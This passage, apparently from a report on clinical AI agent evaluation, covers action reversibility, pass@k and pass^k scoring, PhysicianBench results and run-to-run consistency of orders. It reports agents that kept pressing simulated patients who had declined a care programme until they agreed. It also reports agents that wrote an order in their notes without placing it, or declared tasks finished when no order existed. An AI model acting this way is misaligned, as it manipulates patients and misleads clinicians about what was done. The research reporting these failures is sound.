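An agent that can search the chart, edit draft orders, place live drug orders and message patients has a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least 1 − ρ of the agent's actions, or half in this example, will be hard to undo. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and a clinical agent might run thirty searches for each order. They also make the more useful point that better tools can make an action easier to undo once it has been taken, while better planning cannot. Replacing the live drug order with a draft would raise the ratio to 0.75.

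The two schemes classify messages differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any disclosure to outsiders as irreversible. Either classification can be right for a message to a patient, depending on its content. A correction will probably fix a wrong appointment time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of another patient's HIV result.

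Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn compensation into a score. Before the agent runs, a person writes down how to undo each tool's effect and gives that remedy a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for confidence in it. The scores are:

- *w* for an exact inverse
- *w* for an inverse that works only under some condition, if the condition holds, and 0 if it does not
- *w* × (1 − loss) for a compensating action, where the loss reflects what it fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee
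- 0 for an action that is irreversible or has an effect outside the system

Suppose a hospital gives "cancel the order and discard the prepared dose" a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. POLAR blocks anything that scores under 0.80, so it would block the order. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The scores do not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

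A hospital that applied POLAR's rule strictly would refuse most treatment. Nobody can take back a dose of potassium, so the right dose and an overdose both score 0. Reversibility is therefore a poor test of whether to allow an order, but a better guide to how much checking the order should get before it takes effect, including whether a clinician has to approve it.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent enters a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's chart. The next day someone marks the entry "entered in error", but by then a doctor has copied the allergy into an admission note and another hospital has imported it. FHIR does not link the free text of a note to the entry it came from, so the correction does not reach the copy in the note. Other software may also handle the correction differently. Yegor, an engineer at the record vendor Cerner, wrote on a developers' forum that most applications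 would probably filter out such entries, but that some might have reason to show them. The agent may also lack authority to amend notes that doctors have signed. Years later a doctor could still avoid penicillin because of the copy. The allergy entry itself is restorable, but its consequences are R3 at best, and they become harder to trace with every copy.

A drug order can also be cancelled after the pharmacy has prepared it. "Cancelled" is the correct status, since the patient has had no dose, but the drug may already be on its way to the ward. *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource*, from Britain's NHS, calls for a separate update to the pharmacy if the order has already gone there. Even if the update arrives, the dose is discarded and the pharmacist loses some time. Without it, the drug could still be given although the chart correctly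 shows the order as cancelled.

Outside hospitals, cancellation messages sometimes fail. Watterson and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had stopped. CancelRx helps, but *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* describes two studies in which it stopped the drug in the pharmacy's system only 92.4% and 93% of the time. Messages that arrive can still be ambiguous. One pharmacist checked the patient's record after each cancellation because the prescriber might only be tidying the medication list before sending a renewal. An agent should therefore not report a prescription as undone until the pharmacy has confirmed the cancellation.

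Delay is the hardest case for all three schemes because they classify actions, and an agent that fails to order an antibiotic has taken no action. Helou and colleagues cite a study of sepsis in which delays of more than an hour between order and infusion were associated with significantly higher mortality. Differences between the patients may explain part of this association, but a later order cannot undo the delay. A guard that holds an antibiotic order for approval can cause the same delay. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often their guard would request approval, but not how long the responses would take.

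Hospitals already make an emergency exception to pharmacist review when waiting could harm a critically ill patient, as *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* explains. An agent's orders need a similar exception, with a time limit on each request for approval and a named clinician who takes over when the time runs out.

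## Success in one attempt, in any attempt and in every attempt

When a wrong order can take effect before anyone withdraws it, a hospital needs to know how often an agent gets an order right the first time. Not every published success rate measures this. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 had a single-attempt success rate of 46.3%. The same runs gave an estimated 57.4% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and all three attempts succeeded on 28.0% of tasks.

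### Three ways to count success

An attempt is one complete run at a task, from the instruction to the final answer. It can include many requests to the record server. If the server refuses a request and the agent corrects it and continues, that is still the same attempt.

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of completing a certain task in any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. Then:

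- pass@1 = *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds
- pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed

An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 51.2% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). As *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches 100% and pass^*k* approaches zero, although the agent stays the same. A benchmark averages each measure over all its tasks.

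Nobody can observe *p* directly, so researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and estimate:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. If *c* of the *n* runs succeeded, the share of these groups of *k* that contain only failures is C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and the share that contain only successes is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

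Here is an invented example with four potassium tasks and three runs of each.

| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4.1, nothing to order | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 3.2 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Level 2.9 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3.2, failing kidneys | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
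| Average | 6 of 12 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 33% | 25% |

For the patient with a level of 2.9, for example, one of three runs succeeded. Two of the three possible pairs of runs include that success, so pass@2 is 67%.

Under pass@3, a task counts as solved if any of its three attempts succeeded. People sometimes confuse this with the average over the three attempts, which is pass@1 and is 50% in this example.

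Pass@1 measures success in a single attempt, but researchers often run a task many times to estimate it. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), developers report pass@1 for most code-writing models, but the number of samples they use varies. StarCoder's developers used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they could reach only through an API. Averaging more runs makes the estimate of pass@1 steadier without giving the model extra chances.

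### From code to customer service

Pass@*k* comes from research on programs that write programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the idea from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and added the estimator above. They tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems, each with about eight tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one passed every test for 70.2% of the problems.

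The researchers also pointed out that pass@*k* is the score of the best of *k* samples when an "oracle" that already knows the tests chooses among them. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Generating 100 samples therefore brought a gain of about 7 percentage points over a single sample without the tests, compared with about 40 with them.

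*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k* for a different kind of work. Its agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and a program compares the final database with the one that the right actions would have produced. Many customers bring a company much the same request, so an agent that handles it correctly only some of the time will fail some of them. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts. Yao and colleagues describe pass@*k* as suited to discovering solutions and pass^*k* as suited to measuring reliability.

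### The argument for scoring one attempt

Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, report only pass@1 because in healthcare "even a single incorrect action or response can have significant consequences". That is a good reason to want few errors. It is not yet a reason to reject pass@*k*, since a bug in a program can have significant consequences too. The difference lies in what happens to the failed attempts. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

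1. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell the successes from the failures before relying on any of them.
2. Programmers can do this. They run each candidate program against tests on an isolated machine and delete the ones that fail.
3. A live clinical order takes effect once the record system accepts it, so staff may act on a failed attempt before the next one begins.
4. No test reveals which order is right for the patient.

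If all four hold, extra attempts at an order carry a cost that pass@*k* ignores.

The patient with a potassium level of 3.2 needs 30 mEq. Suppose an agent orders 300 mEq in its first attempt, orders 30 mEq for another patient in its second, and gets everything right in its third. The task counts as solved under pass@3, although the record now holds two dangerous orders beside the correct one. Repeated success can also do harm, because two correct attempts leave two live orders and the patient may get 60 mEq.

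This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they restore the record before every attempt. PhysicianBench, for instance, runs each attempt on a fresh server, so its pass@3 describes three attempts on identical copies of a patient's record. In a hospital, a second attempt would start from a chart that already contains the orders from the first.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because partial tests exist. A maximum-dose rule rejects 300 mEq of potassium but accepts 3. For this task, a few lines of code could calculate the right dose from the laboratory result and reject every other dose. But a hospital with such code hardly needs a language model to work out the dose. Agents are most useful in cases that call for judgement, where a hospital usually has no answer to check against. PhysicianBench can grade such cases only because a specialist had already answered each one.

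### What a single-attempt score leaves out

A single run per task can't show whether an error would recur. A steady agent that always completes the same 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 50 has a pass@1 of 50%, as does an erratic agent with an even chance on every task. Their pass^3, the chance of completing a task in all three attempts, is 50% for the steady agent and 12.5% for the erratic one. A hospital could learn which tasks not to give the steady agent, but it could not safely give the erratic agent any of the 100.

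This is a reason to run each task several times, but not to give credit when any run succeeds. Researchers can average the results to get pass@1 and report pass^*k* beside it. Neither score shows whether two failed runs produced the same wrong order or different ones, so researchers have to compare the orders themselves to find out.

Drafts are a more serious problem for the argument, because the third premise does not apply to them. An agent could prepare three draft orders and leave a clinician to sign one, so that the clinician checks the drafts as tests check code. Pass@3 is then a useful upper bound, the success rate the pair would reach if the clinician always recognised a correct draft and never signed a wrong one. If the clinician chose among the drafts at random, the success rate would fall to pass@1. Reviewing three drafts also takes more time than reviewing one, which may cancel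 the benefit of using an agent.

Retrying a refused request is safe, but MedAgentBench fails an agent for a single invalid action. PhysicianBench returns the error to the agent and lets it continue, which is closer to how a hospital would want an agent to work.

No pass rate accounts for severity. A needless blood test and a tenfold overdose each count as one failed task, so an agent that makes twenty harmless mistakes scores worse than one that makes ten lethal ones. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. For orders, benchmarks should at least report failures by level of harm, as Ghafouri's catalogue of injected errors does.

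### PhysicianBench

PhysicianBench (May 2026) is the most informative test so far of agents that write to clinical records, because it uses long tasks (27 tool calls on average), executes the agents' writes, and repeats every task three times. Liu and colleagues drew its 100 tasks across 21 specialties from a pool of 185 written consultations. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the instructions, reasoning and grading.

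The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create something in it (a drug order, a request for a test or referral, an appointment or a message), and one saves a written document such as a care plan. The agent may take up to 100 turns and can look up an order it has just placed.

Grading relies on 670 checkpoints, usually between five and nine per task, which cover data retrieval, clinical reasoning, orders and the written document. For orders, a script searches the server for the expected resource, such as a prescription for the right drug in the right dose range. For much of the reasoning and writing, a language model grades the text against a rubric. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so an agent with a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent checkpoints would complete only 48% of its tasks.

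GPT-5.5 had the highest score on all three measures, and its pass@1 varied little between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. It did best on working up a problem and assessing risk (54.9%) and worse on prescribing (41.0%) and treatment planning (40.7%).

Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of the checkpoints that GPT-5.5 failed, documentation for 28.1%, orders for 19.4% and data retrieval for 10.0%. Most of its reasoning failures were answers that left out details such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning, and outright wrong conclusions were rare. Many failed tasks would therefore have given a doctor useful information, so the 46.3% would understate GPT-5.5's value as an adviser.

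The failures on orders are more worrying. In GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models whose errors Liu and colleagues examined closely, the main cause was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who read such a note would probably assume that the order was in the system.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 made both this error and a dangerous one. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because the signal from her pituitary gland had failed. The agent wrongly concluded that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased and recommended fludrocortisone, a hormone drug she did not need that could raise her blood pressure and lower her potassium. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never placed one. The run passed two of the six checkpoints.

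### How much the tasks differ

The pass@3 of 57.4% must be corrected before it can be compared with the other scores. Liu and colleagues cite the estimator of Chen, Tworek and colleagues, but with three runs and *k* = 3 that estimator gives each task either 0 or 1, so the average over 100 tasks must be a whole percentage. The published figure fits a different formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/3)³, which gives a task with one success in three runs a score of 0.70 instead of 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues warn against this formula because it is biased.

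Every model's pass^3 score is a whole percentage. This fits the definition on Liu and colleagues' project page, which describes pass^3 as the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. Given both formulas, one can calculate from the published scores how many tasks each model solved at least once.

| Model | pass@1 | Published pass@3 | Solved at least once (recalculated) | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
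| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 43% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 43% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.2% | 39% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 33% | 6% |

If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, it would pass all three attempts (pass^3) on about 10% of tasks (0.463³) and at least one of three (pass@3) on about 85% (1 − 0.537³). The actual figures are 28% and 62%, which suggests that its chance of success varies from task to task.

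| Successful runs out of three | GPT-5.5's tasks (recalculated) | Expected with a 46.3% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 35 |
| 1 | 13 | 40 |
| 0 | 38 | 15 |

Some tasks are far harder for GPT-5.5 than others. It succeeded in either every attempt or none on two-thirds of the tasks. If all tasks had the same chance of success, most would be in the middle rows, with one or two successes. Part of the difference is related to specialty: GPT-5.5 completed 59.0% of attempts in endocrinology and 29.2% in kidney medicine and urology, though the kidney and urology group has only eight tasks.

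These counts also show that retrying would achieve little. GPT-5.5 failed 161 of its 300 runs, and 114 of those failures came from the 38 tasks that it never solved. When one run of a task failed, another run of the same task succeeded only about 21% of the time, so a clinician who rejected a bad set of orders and asked for a new one would usually get another that failed. If a reviewer caught every failure and allowed up to three attempts per task, the success rate would rise from 46.3% to 62%.

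When one run succeeded, another run of the same task failed about 24% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved 62 tasks at least once, but it also failed 34 of those at least once. A hospital that saw the agent succeed once on a typical case therefore couldn't assume that it would succeed on the same case again.

Three runs are too few to classify any single task with confidence. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it three times in a row about half the time, so GPT-5.5 may sometimes be able to solve some of the 38 unsolved tasks. Some of the variation may also come from the language model that grades the written work, which might score two similar notes differently.

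### Scores for newer models

PhysicianBench's public leaderboard lists no model newer than GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since, and the best of them would probably score above 46.3%, but there are no comparable scores to show by how much.

Tang and Wang (2026) reran the 100 tasks in October 2026 with eight models, some of them newer, for *MedHarnessBench*. Their results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. They report a pass@3 of 38% for GPT-5.5, lower than its single-attempt success rate in the original study. Claude Sonnet 5 got 17%, about half the published pass@3 of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and Wang say they used the shortcut formula that fits the published PhysicianBench figures, but their scores for the full set of tasks correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so it is unclear exactly what they counted.

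GPT-5.5's much lower score five months later is more likely due to a difference in the software around the model, or in the grading, than to a decline in the model itself. When Tang and Wang added their own software for tracking progress and checking actions, GPT-5.5 rose from 38% to 45% and Kimi K2.7 Code from 2% to 15%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a separate comparison on medical tasks, attributes about a quarter of the variation in results to such software and its interaction with the model. A hospital should therefore look for scores from the combination of model and software it plans to use.

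The same Stanford group, HealthRex, plans a successor called PhysicianBench-UI. It will be built on the group's *SimEHR*, a simulation of a commercial record system's screens that an agent operates by mouse and keyboard. Agents will then also have to sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft.

### Two other tests with repeated runs

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time also appears when agents only read data. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a set of 366 tasks about two databases of intensive-care patients. A language model plays a user who begins with a vague question, and the agent has to clarify it, search the database and report the answer. In 286 tasks the user adds details step by step, and in the other 80 the user changes the goal along the way, for example by asking about a drug's generic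 equivalent when the brand name returns no patients. Each agent tried every task five times.

| Model | Type of question | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Added details | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Added details | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | Changing goal | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Changing goal | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |

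These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The simulated user words its messages differently in each run, which makes the test harder than repeating an identical request but also more realistic, since two doctors seldom phrase a question the same way.

A wrong answer from a read-only agent leaves the record intact, and the user can ask again, so pass@5 is more defensible here than for orders. It still assumes that the user can recognise the right answer. Someone who asks how many patients received a certain drug, and gets 41 the first time and 57 the second, knows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. A user who asks only once doesn't see the discrepancy.

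*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026; also written CHI-Bench) tests agents on 75 tasks from three jobs in American healthcare administration: requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, reviewing such a request on the insurer's behalf, and enrolling patients in programmes that coordinate their care. Once an agent submits a step or passes the case on, it can't edit or repeat that step. Across 30 combinations of model and software, the highest pass@1 was 28.0% and the highest pass^3 was 18.7%, both from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 20.9%, a pass@3 of 30.7% and a pass^3 of 9.3%.

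The choice of measure can change which agent looks best. Claude Opus 4.6's overall pass@3 is the average of its scores on the three jobs, which have 25 tasks each.

| Model | Tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All 75 | 28.0% | 38.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 75 | 24.4% | 41.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Insurer's review | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
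| Claude Opus 4.7 | Care coordination | 32.0% | 64.0% | 8.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the 75 tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), and Opus 4.6 solved 29. But Opus 4.7 solved only 8 tasks in all three attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved 14. Choosing by pass@3 would therefore favor the less reliable agent. With so few tasks, the difference between 31 and 29 could easily be chance.

The results in the last two rows are close to those of the imaginary steady and erratic agents. As an insurer's reviewer, Opus 4.6 solved 11 of 25 tasks at least once and 10 of them every time. In care coordination, Opus 4.7 solved 16 of 25 at least once but only 2 every time. Care coordination requires a conversation with a simulated patient. That conversation can go differently in each run, which may explain much of the inconsistency.

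As on PhysicianBench, agents often left tasks unfinished. In 23.3% of the failed runs, the agent never took the final action that the task required, such as submitting the request. Chen, Metelski and colleagues also found 337 failed runs in which a patient declined to join a care programme and the agent, instead of accepting the refusal as it should have, kept rewording and expanding the offer until the patient said yes.

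## Whether the same request produces the same order

Consistency is the degree to which an agent does the same thing each time it gets the same request. It is different from accuracy. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent but entirely unreliable.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that one model became more accurate as it became less consistent. They had two small models record blood pressures in MedAgentBench, running each of ten tasks five times per model. Qwen3-4B passed all 50 runs. With almost no randomness, Llama-3.1-8B made the same entry in all five runs of each task and failed every time. With more randomness, its entries varied on all ten tasks, and 28% of the runs passed.

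Consistent mistakes are easier to find and prevent. If an agent always orders potassium in milligrams, a single test can reveal the problem, and the hospital can block any potassium order that is not in milliequivalents. But if nobody runs that test, every patient with low potassium gets the wrong dose.

### Why outputs vary

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, the chance of picking a token is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the probability the model computed for that token.

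Suppose a model has written "30" in a potassium order and assigns a 60% probability to "mEq" and 40% to "mg" as the next token. At temperature 0.7, "mg" still has a 36% chance. At 0.05, "mg" would appear about once in 3,300 orders. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical output, because a shared server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics chips change the order of their additions with the size of the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the small rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

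Batch size depends on how busy the server is. In an analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason that hosted models' output varies. The company also released software that keeps results the same whatever the batch size, and the programs that run models on servers have begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

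Bellibatlu and colleagues tested batching on their own machine by running each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings 20 times at temperature zero. When the server handled one request at a time, all 20 replies were identical in every combination. When other requests shared the batch, the replies varied in four of the 12 combinations, including some with a fixed random seed. The differences were small. For one prompt about a deteriorating patient, the replies recommended the same action but differed on the type of shock. A prompt that asked only for a laboratory value always got the same reply.

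Small differences between runs matter more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot may only word its answer differently, but two runs of an agent can take different actions, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. If one run searches for potassium under the wrong code and finds nothing, every later step depends on that empty result. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the five runs of every task already differed at the agent's first turn.

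### Fifty tasks, five runs each

Bellibatlu and colleagues took the first ten tasks from each of the five MedAgentBench task types that can require a write. They ran each task five times with each of two models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. They compressed both models to four bits per parameter and ran them on one consumer graphics card. A hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company could run models of this size itself.

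The study calls every write an order, even a recorded blood pressure. It compares orders only on tasks where at least one of the five runs placed one, which it calls "ordering groups". It has four measures of how the orders differ:

- **Order-set divergence:** the five runs did not all send exactly the same orders to the same addresses. Even a label counts, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" in one run and "Orthopedic surgery referral" in another, with the same code.
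- **Omission split:** some runs placed an order and others did not. On three referral tasks, Qwen3-4B placed the referral in four runs, but in the fifth it sent malformed data, tried again and repeated the error.
- **Endpoint divergence:** the runs sent their orders to different addresses on the server, such as `/fhir/ServiceRequest` in one run and `/fhir/` in another.
- **Clinical-content divergence:** the runs recorded different codes, values, drugs or doses. For one blood pressure of 118/77, Llama-3.1-8B entered "118/77" under the systolic code in one run, 118 under the diastolic code in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third.

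| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in any run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Order-set divergence | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Omission split | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Endpoint divergence | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical-content divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Average success, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

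Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 was inconsistent across runs on all 43 tasks where it placed an order, and the differences were never only in labels. The clinical content changed on 28 tasks. The item code differed on 23 of them, a recorded value on 18, the medication on five and the dose on three, with some overlap. In one magnesium task, the agent ordered one gram of the drug in one run and posted an Observation in another.

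On 26 tasks, the agent placed an order in some of the five runs but not in others. Some of these tasks may have called for no order, so it is unclear from the study how many of the 26 involved a missing order and how many an unnecessary one. But the right answer was the same in all five runs, so the agent was wrong at least once on each task. Few of the 72 runs without an order ended in a visible error, and in 61 of them the agent declared that it had finished.

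A task counts as divergent if even one run differs, so adding runs can raise the count but never lower it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differ. If four runs agree and the fifth does not, four of the ten possible pairs differ, or 40%. The average share was 78% for Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 and 33% at 0.05. For Qwen3-4B, it was 29% at 0.7 and 8% at 0.05.

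Higher temperature made both models less consistent. Part of the increase in inconsistency for Llama-3.1-8B came from tasks on which it had placed no orders at a temperature of 0.05. Of the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent at 0.7 and none became consistent.

On 22 of the 43 tasks, MedAgentBench gave all five runs the same verdict although their orders differed. The verdict was always a failure, so the scores were correct, but they hid differences that matter to a hospital, because a check that catches a wrong code will not catch a missing order.

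### Two addresses and one reply

Endpoint divergence can determine whether an order is stored. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same ServiceRequest to both addresses on the server software that comes with MedAgentBench. At `/fhir/ServiceRequest`, the server returned 201, "Created", and stored the request. At `/fhir/`, it returned 400 and stored nothing.

During a benchmark run, the agent would get MedAgentBench's usual success message in both cases. The grading script does not have this fault, and none of the 251 runs that passed had sent an order to an address that the server would refuse. On a real server, an agent that used the wrong address would see the error and might correct it, so these results probably overstate how many orders would be lost this way. However, an agent might not correct the error, since Qwen3-4B repeated its malformed referrals after getting one.

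Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks return the error a real server would. Refused requests change nothing on the server, so returning these errors would not require resetting the record between runs.

### How far the results apply

The study shows that an agent's orders can vary for the same request, but its rates are weak evidence about better agents. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters and failed most runs. They also used MedAgentBench's original set-up rather than the ready-made tools of Chen and colleagues. Those tools would prevent most of the wrong addresses and malformed requests, but would not stop an agent from choosing a different dose.

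Compression may also have contributed to the inconsistency, but it does not fully explain it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 with eight bits per parameter instead of four, the same ten tasks were still inconsistent. The agent no longer used different addresses, but it omitted the order in some runs of all ten tasks, compared with four tasks in the four-bit version.

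The study's main limitation is that no task passed all five runs while the clinical content of its orders changed. In two tasks that passed every run, the orders differed only in their labels. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in varying ways, but not that an agent varies what it orders on tasks it reliably passes.

### Repeated runs with stronger models

No published study seems to have compared the orders that a frontier model writes when it repeats the same clinical task. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is suitable for such a comparison. It has 43 tasks about appointments and genetic testing. The agent changes records on a server that the researchers can reset, and software checks both the agent's answer and the final state of the record. Mokssit and colleagues ran each task three times but, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, compared only whether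 the runs succeeded. Liu and colleagues did the same in PhysicianBench.

The closest evidence from a frontier model comes from an agent that only reads records. In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol 1,800 questions about hospital patients, such as which drugs or laboratory tests would come next, and ran the full set five times. The overall score varied only from 59.3 to 59.6 out of 100, but the model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 70.8% of the questions. On another 10.1%, the answers differed but received the same score.

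The 70.8% includes 720 yes-or-no questions, on which agreement is easier, so the model probably agreed with itself less often on the others. But a frontier model would probably repeat a potassium dose set by a formula more often than a choice of a patient's next drug, because the formula gives only one answer, while several drugs can be reasonable.

Studies outside medicine also find variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran 19 office and data tasks ten times each with six models, the newest from 2025. On scales where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details the agent entered into them scored 0.69. Yagubyan calls the differences in detail benign because they did not predict whether a task succeeded. Many were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. In a drug order, however, the details include the patient, the drug and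 the dose, so a hospital could not assume that differences in them were harmless.

More recent models vary too. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports that after a request timed out, frontier models took the same next action in two runs of the same case 82% of the time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs but completed only 241 tasks in all 20 runs, so more than a quarter of its successes were on tasks it also failed at least once. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had both successes and failures on about 78% of the tasks.

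### Consistency as one part of reliability

A consistent agent can still fail when a doctor words a request differently or a search times out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first published in February 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, based on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat it, and measures them with 12 metrics. The potassium examples here are not from the paper.

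| Dimension | Meaning | Potassium example | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs go the same way | The agent orders 30 mEq every time | Agents often fail tasks that they can solve |
| Robustness | Small changes and technical faults do little damage | A reworded request still leads to 30 mEq | Most models handle faults well, but many are sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its results | The agent reports low confidence when its dose is wrong | Confidence is better on average, but often fails to single out the errors |
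| Safety | The agent rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | An error leads to a needless blood test, not an overdose | Newer models break fewer rules, but serious violations still occur |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve web browsing and files. They used 26 airline customer service tasks from *τ-bench* whose answers other researchers had verified. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA.

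For each task, they calculate the consistency of the outcome from *p*, the share of runs that succeed:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers corrected the mistake after readers reported it, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Figures from the first preprint are therefore too low.

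The top-ranked agent on Princeton's leaderboard has an outcome consistency of 0.83, which means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 18–27% of tasks. The bottom-ranked agent completes only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

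The overall reliability score may understate progress because it averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness had little room to rise. All 15 agents already scored at least 0.84 out of 1 for robustness. Neither benchmark is clinical, and each model ran in only one software set-up per benchmark.

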